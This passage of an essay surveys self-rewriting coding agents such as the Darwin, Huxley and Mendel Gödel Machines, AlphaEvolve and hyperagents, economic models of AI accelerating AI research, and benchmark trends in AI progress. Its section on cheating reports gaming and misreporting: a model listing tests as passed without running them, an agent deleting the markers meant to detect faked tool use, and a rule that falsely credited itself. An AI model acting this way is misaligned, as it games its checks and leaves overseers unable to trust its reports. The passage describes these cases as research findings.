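The clade measure had correlations of 0.78 and 0.63 with long-run improvement on the two benchmarks, compared with 0.27 to 0.44 for the measures in earlier systems. On 60 SWE-bench tasks, the score rose from 40 to 56.7 per cent, and the search used less than half the processor time of the Darwin Gödel Machine. According to The Decoder, the system rewrites Python files, test scripts and tools, so it changes how the language model operates but not the knowledge stored in it.

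Wang and colleagues also prove that, under strict conditions, perfect knowledge of each clade's future would be enough to imitate a Gödel machine. They assume that only the final agent counts, tests can be repeated without affecting one another, every rewrite uses the same amount of resources, and proofs use none. The original Gödel machine has a single life and uses resources at every step of its search. The theorem therefore links the two designs by removing most of what made the first one hard. The working system also has only an estimate of each clade's future.

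### AlphaEvolve

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is probably the most useful of these systems, although it mostly rewrites programs other than itself. In *AlphaEvolve*, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) describe a loop in which language models propose changes to a piece of code, an automatic evaluator scores each version, and the best versions are changed again. The user supplies the scoring rule, which the system cannot change, and the first version of the code. Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* adds that this code should already work before the search begins.

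The results include a way to multiply two four-by-four tables of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best general method had needed 49. AlphaEvolve also sped up the training of Gemini, the family of language models it runs on. According to Google DeepMind (2025), it sped up an important calculation in that training by 23 per cent, which shortened the training by 1 per cent.

The difference between these two figures shows why such loops are slow to accelerate. The calculation is only a small part of the training, so even making it instantaneous would have saved only a few per cent of the training time. Shorter training also does not automatically produce a better AlphaEvolve, because people still decide what to do with the time saved.

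### The successors of 2026

In the systems described so far, people wrote the procedure for improvement. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put that procedure inside the program that the system can edit. A hyperagent has one part that does the task and another that rewrites both parts. Everything else, including the archive, works much as it did in the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the language model still does not change.

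This change made little difference in programming, although the score on Polyglot still rose from 8.4 to 26.7 per cent. It mattered more in predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper, where hyperagents went from 0 to 71 per cent correct, ahead of a hand-built system at 63 per cent. The starting score of 0 is misleading, because the first agent failed to give its answers in the required format. The change also mattered more in designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot, where hyperagents went from 0.06 to 0.37 on a scale where a standard hand-written reward gets 0.35. A version of the Darwin Gödel Machine that people had adapted to each task did nearly as well, and the difference was not statistically significant.

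The most interesting changes were to the rewriting process itself. Some hyperagents built a record of past scores and, without being told to, kept notes on lessons learned. In one note, a hyperagent recorded that the latest version accepted 94 per cent of papers because the previous change had overcorrected.

Later in 2026, *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) described a system that bases each edit on better evidence. Earlier systems usually looked at one failed task at a time. This one can also compare an agent's attempts at two tasks to find a weakness common to both, or compare two unrelated agents' attempts at the same task to see what one did that the other didn't. It chooses which agents to test and modify in the same way as the Huxley-Gödel Machine.

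The scores are the highest of the group. With Qwen3.6, an open-weight Chinese model, the agent improved from 68.3 to 78.3 per cent on about 60 SWE-bench tasks and from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on a similar number of Polyglot tasks. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 73.3 and 77.9 per cent from the same starting agent with the same number of tests. The lead on SWE-bench is about three tasks, which could easily be luck. The lead on Polyglot is much larger, and the agent scored almost exactly the same on the full set of 225 tasks, most of which were not used in its development. A run took 96 hours for SWE-bench and 40 for Polyglot on eight Nvidia H100 chips.

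### Cheating on the test

A system that keeps whatever scores well may find ways to score well without doing the job. This happened in a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine. The language model behind it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, sometimes wrote out results for tests it had not run. In one case it listed six tests as passed without running any. Zhang and colleagues asked the system to rewrite its agents to prevent this.

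To detect the fakes, they put special markers around the record of every real use of a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool it had not used. One agent reached a perfect score after two rewrites by removing the markers from its records, against instructions. The detector then had nothing to find, but the model could still invent results. Another agent made real progress and scored 1.67 out of 2. Hiding the detector's code from the agents made this cheating less common but did not end it.

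In the early 1980s Douglas Lenat built EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb and rated each rule by the discoveries it had helped to make. One rule got a very high rating by adding its own name to the credits for other rules' discoveries.

A true Gödel machine would also be vulnerable to this, because its proofs concern the formal goal, not what the designer intended. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms adds three points of reward whenever two particular bits of input are both 1. A rewrite that provably kept those bits at 1 would score highly, even if it worked by tampering with a sensor. Requiring proof would at least rule out changes that only appeared to raise the formal reward during testing.

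### Do the gains speed up?

Benchmark scores cannot show unlimited acceleration, because they stop at 100 per cent. The table therefore also gives the share of the original failures that each system eliminated.

| System | Benchmark | Before | After | Failures eliminated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 20.0% | 50.0% | 38% |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 40.0% | 56.7% | 28% |
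| Mendel Gödel Machine | SWE-bench | 68.3% | 78.3% | 32% |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 14.2% | 30.7% | 19% |
| Hyperagents | Polyglot | 8.4% | 26.7% | 20% |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Polyglot | 50.8% | 93.2% | 86% |

On SWE-bench, each system removed about a third of the failures, with no sign of an upward trend. The Mendel Gödel Machine did far better on Polyglot, but people had designed its improved method of learning from failures. Starting scores on SWE-bench rose from 20 to 68 per cent. The comparison is rough because the systems used different starting agents and tasks, but much of that rise probably came from better language models, which companies had trained in the usual way.

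The hyperagents provide the most direct test of whether improvement leads to further improvement. Zhang and her co-authors took hyperagents that had practised on papers and robots and gave them a new task, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. They froze the rewriting part and allowed it 50 attempts to produce a good grader. Inexperienced rewriters had a typical score of 0, while experienced ones reached 0.63. Transferring only the rewriting part worked almost as well as transferring the whole agent, so the system had learned something general about how to improve agents.

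However, the advantage was mostly a head start. When both groups had 200 rounds and could keep changing their rewriting parts, the experienced hyperagents reached 0.64 and the inexperienced ones 0.61, a difference that could be due to chance. Some of the early gain may also have come from learning to give grades in the required format, since the first agents again scored 0 for not using it. Zhang and colleagues say their results do not yet establish self-accelerating improvement.

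Improvements often carry over to other models and tasks, but unevenly. When the Darwin Gödel Machine's best SWE-bench agent switched to the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5 per cent of the tasks, while the original agent solved 19 per cent with the same model. But the agent developed on Polyglot scored only about one percentage point higher than the original when it switched from o3-mini to either of two Claude models. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of programming problems, the Mendel Gödel Machine's Polyglot agent raised the score from 16.7 to 26.7 per cent, while the Huxley-Gödel Machine's agent lowered it to 13.3 per cent.

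A likely reason for the levelling off is that all the self-rewriting agents in the table improve the scaffold around a fixed language model. A better scaffold helps the model use abilities it already has, and eventually there is little left to gain. Zhang and her co-authors suggest letting a system rewrite its own training program as well, but each experiment would then require training a model, which costs far more than editing Python code.

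### Are these the machines Schmidhuber expected?

In 2006 Schmidhuber wondered whether practical Gödel machines might begin runaway self-improvement around 2030. In a later email interview, *Q&A with Jürgen Schmidhuber on risks from AI*, he thought it highly probable that at some point in "the next few decades" an AI would rewrite itself to massively superhuman intelligence within hours or days, mainly because some of his group's work seemed "almost there".

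The systems of 2025 and 2026 arrived a few years before his date, and they are practical. They are closer to his success-story algorithm than to the Gödel machine, since they choose which changes to keep based on test results and can't guarantee that a change will help in the long run. Relying on tests also lets them avoid the obstacle from Löb's theorem, because no agent has to prove that its successor's reasoning is sound.

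They also fall short of full self-reference. A Gödel machine can rewrite all its software, including its test for accepting changes. In the main experiments with hyperagents, people fixed the language model, the tasks, the scoring and the rule for choosing parents. Zhang and colleagues got promising early results when they let the system improve the rule for choosing parents, but they otherwise kept it fixed to isolate the effect of self-modification. They also consider a fixed outer loop safer, and the agent that removed its markers is a good reason not to let a system score its own work.

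## Models of machines speeding up AI research

The usual explanation for how growth in AI could become hyperbolic is a feedback loop in which AI does the research that improves AI. Self-rewriting coding agents are a small example, but they change only the program around a fixed language model. In the full loop, machines would also design and train the models, and each generation would do the research for the next.

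### Good's argument

Good concluded in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that an ultraintelligent machine would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion", and that people would never need to invent anything else. He also forecast that such a machine would more likely than not exist before the end of the twentieth century, according to the extracts in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*.

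Good's "unquestionably" is too strong, because every machine could design a better one without causing an intelligence explosion. The gains might be 10 points of ability, then 5, then 2.5, and so on, in which case the total gain never passes 20 points. Or the gains might stay equal but each take twice as long to find as the last. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) makes the same objection. Whether progress accelerates depends on how fast the problems get harder compared with how fast the researchers improve.

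AI researchers have long been divided over whether AI that does nearly all research could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In the survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave the argument that it could a 41 to 60 per cent chance of being broadly correct, as in earlier surveys going back to 2016.

### Solomonoff's infinity point

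Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, put the loop into equations. He let c stand for the size of the computer science community, people and machines together, with the human community as 1. He let x stand for the computing power that a dollar buys, and R for the rate of spending on artificial scientists:

dc/dt = R × x

d(ln x)/dt = A × c

Under these equations, the community grows as fast as money can buy machines, and computing power per dollar improves at a rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set A at 0.173 so that a community of size 1 would double computing power per dollar every four years, which he thought was the rate people were achieving at the time. A community of size 2 would double it in two years.

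The equations combine into one. Since dx/dt = A × c × x, and x is (dc/dt)/R, it follows that R dx = A × c dc. Adding this up from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives

dc/dt = R + A(c² − 1)/2.

Once c is large, the c² term dominates and growth is hyperbolic. Solomonoff called the date at which c becomes infinite the "infinity point".

He expected people to spend $10 million a year. Hardware with the power of a brain cost perhaps $10 million in 1985, so 10,000 such machines, enough to match the human community, would have cost $100 billion. With prices halving every four years, they would cost $100 million in about 2025. The infinity point would follow about 11 years later, in 2036, close to Schmidhuber's 2040. The wait would be about four and a half years with ten times the spending, or about 21 years with a tenth of it.

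The date was much less certain than this suggests, because the machines also needed software as good as a human scientist. Solomonoff thought the necessary general theory of problem solving could take from one to 50 years. He thought the scientific community would grow at least a hundredfold in those 11 years, though he didn't expect a literal infinity. For comparison, he imagined people receiving relativity, aeroplanes, quantum mechanics, nuclear power, lasers and computers in a single year.

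The weakest part of the model is its assumption that a fixed amount of work, equal to four years' effort by the original research community, doubles computing power per dollar no matter how many doublings have come before.

### When ideas get harder to find

The history of chips contradicts that assumption. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and three co-authors found that keeping Moore's law going took about 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971. They found a similar pattern in farming and medicine.

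A feedback loop can continue even as new ideas get harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times, while research effort doubled only about four times, so each doubling of effort went with about five doublings of the transistor count. At that ratio, progress could accelerate if better chips did the research for the next ones and factories could keep up.

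For software, the corresponding number is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Suppose machines do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. If software efficiency S doubles, the same chips can run twice as many artificial researchers, so research effort per year is proportional to S.

Automated AI research could start with a large number of artificial researchers. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10¹³ tokens, or fragments of text, a day. An AI agent uses about 500,000 tokens on a research task that would take a person eight hours. OpenAI could therefore run 20 million artificial researchers, give or take a factor of ten, provided that expert-level AI costs no more to run than today's systems.

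If S grows as cumulative effort to the power r, each doubling of S requires 2^(1/r) times as much effort as the last. But twice as many researchers are now available to supply it, so the time changes by a factor of

2^(1/r)/2 = 2^(−(1 − 1/r)).

The table starts with a first doubling of 12 months.

| r | Each doubling's length compared with the last | First four doublings (months) | Time for ten doublings | Time until S becomes infinite |
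| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 71% | 12, 8.5, 6, 4.2 | 3.3 years | 41 months |
| 1.2 | 89% | 12, 10.7, 9.5, 8.5 | 6.3 years | 110 months |
| 1 | 100% | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 10 years | never |
| 0.9 | 108% | 12, 13, 14, 15.1 | 14.5 years | never |
| 0.5 | 200% | 12, 24, 48, 96 | 1,023 years | never |

At r = 2, each fourfold gain takes half as long as the one before, so this loop would produce Schmidhuber's halving pattern if every milestone represented a fourfold gain. Schmidhuber did not propose this link, and nothing in the history of calculators and the Web suggests it. But the calculation shows that a plausible mechanism could make progress converge on a date.

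The loops with r = 0.9 and r = 1.2 differ less than the last column suggests. The first keeps slowing down and the second reaches infinity in a finite time, but the first takes only about twice as long to achieve the initial thousandfold gain.

### Estimates of r

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r from the history of three areas of AI research. Chan and colleagues report that the pair's central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9. Two of the three 90 per cent ranges extend below 1, and the widest runs from 0.4 to 2.7.

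Chan and colleagues average these results and calculate what would happen after full automation if no other bottleneck appeared. They start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 76 per cent as long as the one before. After about 17 months, progress would be ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's worth of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks.

That scenario depends on the generous assumption, in the averaged estimates, that doubling the number of researchers makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that it less than doubles the speed, because researchers get in one another's way and repeat one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the speed, and r stayed the same, the tenfold acceleration would take about 23 months.

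The estimates also come from years when computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains credited to research may have come from more chips, which would make r too high. But the estimates mostly leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better tools, and this would make r too low. Ho and Whitfill measured the number of researchers by counting authors of published papers, which could bias the result either way.

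A simpler method divides the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Algorithmic efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train a model to a given level of ability. For example, the computation needed to match GPT-2, from 2019, fell about 700-fold by 2026, or 2.5-fold a year. Cunningham and colleagues collect other estimates of efficiency gains, by Ho, Whitfill, Hans Gundlach and their colleagues, and judge that research effort at the leading laboratories has roughly tripled each year. The last column of the table therefore gives the logarithm of each yearly gain divided by the logarithm of 3.

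| What the estimate covers | Efficiency gain per year | Doubling time (months) | Implied r |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main training, small models (Gundlach) | 1.5-fold | 20.5 | 0.4 |
| Main training, largest models (Gundlach) | 2.5-fold | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Main training (Ho, 2024) | 3-fold | 7.6 | 1.0 |
| All software improvements (Whitfill) | 3.5-fold | 6.6 | 1.1 |
| All software improvements (Ho, 2026) | 10-fold | 3.6 | 2.1 |

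These values of r cover nearly the whole range from progress that fizzles out to progress that becomes infinite in a finite time. The method works only while growth is steady, and the rough tripling of effort is also uncertain. Laboratories could resolve much of this uncertainty by publishing how much computation they have used to train models since 2024.

### Computing power for experiments

A million artificial researchers would still need chips to test their ideas. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 about 90 per cent of OpenAI's computing power for research and development went to experiments and the rest to the final training of products.

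A limited supply of chips matters most if an experiment has to be nearly as large as the training run it is meant to improve. If a convincing test takes one per cent of a laboratory's chips for three months, the laboratory can run only 100 tests in that time, however many researchers it has. More efficient software doesn't help by itself, because the laboratory will also use it to train a more capable model, and the tests must grow with the model. If small tests are enough, the limit mostly disappears, since each gain in efficiency allows more of them.

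Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power can replace each other, using changes in their relative prices. Their result depended on whether experiments have to grow with the largest models, which nobody has established. If they do, the limited data suggest that a loop of AI speeding up AI research can't sustain itself with a fixed stock of chips.

Gundlach's work adds a different reason for doubt. Some algorithms pay off only at large scale. The transformer, for instance, gives large gains to models trained with a lot of computing power and small ones to the rest. If most progress has been of this kind, freezing the number of chips would eventually freeze the gains from software too. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme formula,

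C = min(A, T) × T,

where C is ability, A the quality of the algorithms and T the computing power for training. Once A passes T, better algorithms add nothing. But the same researchers point out that people may have developed algorithms for large scales because they knew they would soon have more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different ones.

One practical reply is that researchers already predict the results of large training runs from small ones, and better methods could extend this. Another is that some improvements need little testing at scale, such as AlphaEvolve's faster version of one calculation in Gemini's training. But these improvements are also the most likely to run out. If a calculation already runs at half the speed the hardware allows, research can at most double its speed. AI could then produce a spurt of progress that stops when only the problems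 that need large-scale testing are left.

Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel had anticipated the general objection in *Why an Intelligence Explosion Is Probable*, a chapter in the same 2012 volume as Schmidhuber's. They considered possible bottlenecks, including hardware, software complexity, lack of money and slow experiments. On software, they argued that a machine with human-level ability should understand its own design at least as well as its builders do.

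They were more cautious about experiments, accepting that some cannot go faster however many researchers take part, but they thought it hard to know in advance which ones. For example, waiting for a silicon crystal to grow looks unavoidable, yet a cleverer experimenter might get the same information from tiny experiments that finish much sooner. This is a good reason not to treat today's experiments as a permanent limit. It is weaker as an argument that an explosion is probable, because it includes no estimate of how much time cleverness would save.

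### How long one round of the loop takes

The formula for r treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain going back into research at once. But a laboratory has to train a model before it can use it, and Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this delay substantially changes the mathematics.

Suppose that ability A starts at 2 and grows continuously at the rate A². It becomes infinite after half a unit of time. If the gain of A² instead arrives only at the end of each unit, A goes from 2 to 6, 42, 1,806 and then 3,263,442, but it is finite on every date. The same is true whenever each round of improvement takes at least some minimum time, because only finitely many rounds fit before any given date and each adds a finite amount.

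An infinity therefore requires the rounds to shrink towards zero fast enough for their total length to be finite. Rounds that each take half as long as the last would meet this condition, but rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on would not. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time, and thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring it close to zero. Some rounds, such as an agent rewriting its own instructions, take only seconds, but they improve only a small part of what makes AI good at research.

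Training runs for the largest models can take three months or more. In the example with r = 2, the fifth doubling takes three months and the sixth would take about two. The continuous formula therefore stops being believable after about 34 months, when software efficiency has risen 32-fold and the formula's end date is still seven months away. Laboratories can partly get around this limit by repeatedly improving a model they have already trained, or by training the next one more efficiently.

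Ord expects a different sequence. As machines take over the research, the rounds get shorter and growth is faster than exponential. When the rounds can't get any shorter, growth becomes exponential again, at a much faster rate than before, and later levels off as ability approaches some limit. On this view, Good's intelligence explosion could happen without anything like an Omega point.

A lack of continued acceleration would be only partly reassuring. If machines made research ten times as fast and it then stayed at that speed, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress at the earlier pace.

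### Faster or more intelligent?

Hutter asked in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012) whether a process like this would increase intelligence or only speed. He imagined a simulated society running on a computer that keeps getting faster. If the minds and their surroundings speed up together, the inhabitants notice only that the world outside seems to slow down. If the speed-up were hyperbolic, they would experience an infinite amount of time within a finite period of outside time, without becoming more intelligent.

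If only the minds speed up, though, each one can think longer about everything it observes. Hutter expected this to lead to better decisions, but perhaps only up to a point, since there may be a limit to what anyone can work out from a given amount of information. Noughts and crosses, for instance, has a perfect strategy, and a player who already uses it would not play better with a faster brain.

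He also thought an intelligence explosion implausible in a society with fixed computing power, even if its algorithms improved. Chan and colleagues consider almost exactly this case possible. The disagreement is partly about words, because the modern models usually measure efficiency. When S doubles, the laboratory gets twice as many researchers of the same quality, or the same researchers at twice the speed. Ord therefore calls such a process a "labour explosion".

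*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) explains why the difference matters for research. In the standard economic model, enough first-year computer science students can replace Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli considers this implausible. In his own model, capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the amount of research a chip supplies on those tasks.

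A self-sustaining acceleration requires AI's efficiency and capability both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit overall progress. Fast gains in capability aren't enough either, because without gains in efficiency the laboratory spreads the same amount of artificial labour over more and more tasks. But AI never has to do every task, as long as the share that needs people shrinks quickly.

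Using recent data, Tadepalli estimates the returns to research as 3.45 for capability (95 per cent range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both must exceed 1 for an explosion. When he drew each input at random from its uncertainty distribution, 49 per cent of the draws produced an explosion. That share was zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency gains and 85 per cent among the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, so the true chance is probably lower than 49 per cent.

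### How much AI speeds up research now

The best-known controlled study found that AI made programmers slower. In early 2025, Joel Becker and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had 16 experienced open-source developers work on 246 tasks from projects they knew well, randomly allowing AI on some tasks and barring it on others. The developers took 19 per cent longer when they could use AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20 per cent faster.

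That result is now a poor guide to what AI can do, since the tools have improved enormously. It is still a good reason to be careful with people's own estimates, which supply much of the newer evidence:

| Measure | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Technical workers' own estimates, METR survey, 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times as productive |
| Anthropic staff's own estimates, April 2026 | about 4 times as productive |
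| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | about 8 times as many lines |
| AI's share of approved code at Anthropic, January 2025 to May 2026 | from a few per cent to over 80% |
| Anthropic research and development done by AI with only high-level supervision, March to August 2026 | from 1% to 26% |

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. This suggests that the company finds the agents useful, but the figure doesn't measure research output.

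Anthropic has also compared how well its models and its researchers judge what to do next. Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time in April 2026, while models from 2025 had done so about half the time. However, GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging problems, which experienced people can solve in hours or days.

### Why most of the code is not most of the research

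The figures in the table differ so much partly because they measure different things. Suppose a researcher spends 40 per cent of the week writing code and the rest choosing experiments, waiting for them and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, the week's work takes

0.6 + 0.4/10 = 0.64

of a week, so research goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding would give only 1.7 times. AI would by then write nearly all the code.

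Lines of code are also a poor measure of work. People write more code when it takes almost no effort, and someone has to check it. The last fifth of the code may contain most of the hard decisions.

Tadepalli's model allows for people moving to the tasks that AI can't do. If AI does a share α of the tasks, and computing power is unlimited, research can grow by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ)),

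where σ measures how well extra work on one task makes up for a lack of work on another. At σ = 0 it doesn't help at all, and Tadepalli uses 0.61. If the 26 per cent of work that Anthropic reports corresponds to 26 per cent of tasks, the limit is 1.35-fold at σ = 0 and about 2.2-fold at σ = 0.61. At 80 per cent, it would be 5-fold or 62-fold. The formula ignores the help that AI gives people with their remaining tasks, but it shows why the last stages of automation could matter far more than the first.

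Labour is also only one input to research. By one estimate, salaries made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models, and most of the rest was hardware. If research output grows with the cube root of labour, in line with that share, making researchers four times as productive with the same chips would multiply output by 4^(1/3), or about 1.6.

Cunningham and colleagues use such figures to ask whether the loop already sustains itself. They measure ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. In past models, gaining one point took roughly 15 per cent more computing power or an equal gain in efficiency. With r = 1, progress therefore accelerates by itself only if a model one point better raises research effort by more than 15 per cent.

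Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI was giving programmers little or no measurable help. If productivity has since risen fourfold, as Anthropic's staff estimated, each point added about 9 per cent. Cunningham and colleagues think that estimate is very likely too high. A twofold gain, at the top of METR's survey range, would mean about 4 per cent per point.

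By this calculation the loop was not yet sustaining itself, although it seems to be getting stronger, since recent models have helped researchers far more than early ones did. But the threshold depends on uncertain estimates of r. If software efficiency grows tenfold a year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7 per cent. The fourfold estimate would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration, but the twofold estimate would not.

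## Whether measured AI progress is accelerating

Repeated tests of AI models are a better guide to the pace of progress than estimates of how much AI speeds up research, which still depend partly on researchers' opinions of their own productivity. Tests are also more reliable than lists of milestones, because a model's failures in 2023 stay on record, while people who compile milestones gradually forget older events. The tests show that AI has improved faster since 2024 than before, and perhaps faster still since late 2025. So far they give little support to the stronger claim that progress is converging on a finite date.

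### The length of task an AI can finish

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, which rates AI systems by how long their tasks take people. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the organisation pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can. It then averages the times of those who succeed. An AI agent makes six attempts at every task, and METR fits a curve that relates its success rate to the human time. A simple version of the curve is

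p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b),

where p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is exactly one half. With a horizon of two hours and b = 1, the agent would succeed on 80 per cent of half-hour tasks and 20 per cent of eight-hour tasks.

A two-hour horizon means that an agent is expected to succeed at about half of tasks that take a person two hours overall, though its success rate varies from task to task. The agent itself usually finishes several times faster than a person. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

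A 50 per cent failure rate would be unacceptable in most jobs, so METR also calculates an 80 per cent horizon. Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that the two horizons had been doubling at almost the same rate, every 212 and 213 days. In the example above, the 50 per cent horizon is four times as long as the 80 per cent horizon, a difference of two doublings. A task that AI could do half the time would therefore become one it could do 80 per cent of the time about 14 months later.

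Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) published the first trend in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They found that the time horizon had doubled steadily, about every seven months, since 2019, though they thought growth might have sped up in 2024. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the measurement with 228 tasks instead of 170.

| Models released | Doubling time, 2025 tasks (days) | Doubling time, 2026 tasks (days) |
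| --- | --- | --- |
| Since 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The ranges are confidence intervals. The first figure in the last column combines both sets of tasks, because METR couldn't retest the oldest models. Some of the apparent speed-up comes from the change of tasks. On the new set, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35 and 57 per cent, while GPT-5's rose by 55 per cent, which made the line between them steeper. The revised estimates cover only 14 models, 11 of which set a record when they came out.

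Even so, progress in 2026 surprised people who knew these figures well. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. She later reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, though the 95 per cent interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

METR added longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

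### An index of many benchmarks

The time horizon relies on one set of tasks, while the Epoch Capabilities Index combines dozens of benchmarks. Few of these benchmarks stay useful for long, because early models score near zero on a hard benchmark, later ones score near 100 per cent, and it can distinguish only the models in between.

To join old benchmarks to new ones, Epoch AI gives each model an ability θ and each benchmark a difficulty b and a steepness a. The model's expected score is

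1/(1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 per cent. A model one unit better should score 73 per cent, and a model two units better should score 88 per cent. Models tested on several benchmarks link those benchmarks together, so models from 2023 and 2026 can be placed on the same scale even if they have no test in common. On this scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

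Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about eight points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. It also estimated that growth in the time horizon sped up by 40 per cent in October 2024. Both changes came around the time companies began to train "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. However, the index is very uncertain for models from before 2023, so the earlier pace is less certain than the later one.

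An index score has no natural zero, so it makes no sense to ask when it doubled, but its points can be related to computing power. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a gain of one point has taken about 15 per cent more computing power, or an equal gain in efficiency. Eight points a year then corresponds to threefold annual growth in computing power, and 15 points to eightfold growth. A straight line on the index therefore represents exponential growth in the computing power, or equivalent efficiency, needed to build the models, and the bend in 2024 represents a switch to a faster exponential.

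### One bend, or a curve with an end date

If the doubling time falls once, from seven months to four, growth is still exponential afterwards. An Omega point would require doubling times to keep shrinking fast enough that their sum is finite.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight curves on four measures of ability. They included a straight line, a pair of straight lines (one for reasoning models and one for earlier models), and a hyperbola that becomes infinite. The researchers fitted each curve to the data up to some date, used it to predict the following six months, then moved the date forward and repeated this. This is a much fairer test than comparing how closely each curve fits past data, because a flexible curve can fit the past well and still predict badly.

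The pair of straight lines fit best on three of the four measures: the capabilities index, the logarithm of the time horizon, and a combination of mathematics benchmarks. Reasoning models began at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that models have only five attempts to solve, a single straight line fit best and there was no acceleration.

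Several accelerating curves predicted nearly as well as the pair of lines, so the test doesn't rule out convergence. It also omitted the most obvious candidate for the time horizon, an ordinary hyperbola. Epoch AI instead fitted a hyperbola to the logarithm of the horizon, which describes far faster growth. METR did fit an ordinary hyperbola to the horizon and reports that an exponential was much better, but the newest models in that comparison were from March 2025.

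The horizons published since then allow a rough check. The next table gives the average doubling time between each model and the one above it, counting a working week as 40 hours.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon | Published range | Doubling time since previous model (months) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour | 0.5–1.8 hours | 5.6 |
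| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours | 3.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | 2.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about 40 hours | | 4.0 |

The four doubling times are weak evidence for or against a convergence, although the first three seem to show one and the fourth breaks the pattern. Opus 4.6 was no better than its predecessor if its true figure was 5.3 hours, and ahead of GPT-6 Astra if it was 66 hours. The choice of models also matters, as the choice of breakthroughs did for Schmidhuber. Restoring o3 and GPT-5 between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5 would replace the doubling time of 3.7 months with three of 1.7, 4.5 and 6.2 months, which looks like a slowdown.

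Trends over whole years are less noisy. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). If it kept falling by 50 days a year, it would be 85 days in 2026 and reach zero in early 2028. If it kept falling by 27 per cent a year instead, it would be 99 days in 2026 and never reach zero. The two projections for 2026 differ by only two weeks, much less than the width of the confidence interval for the trend since 2023, which is nearly eight weeks.

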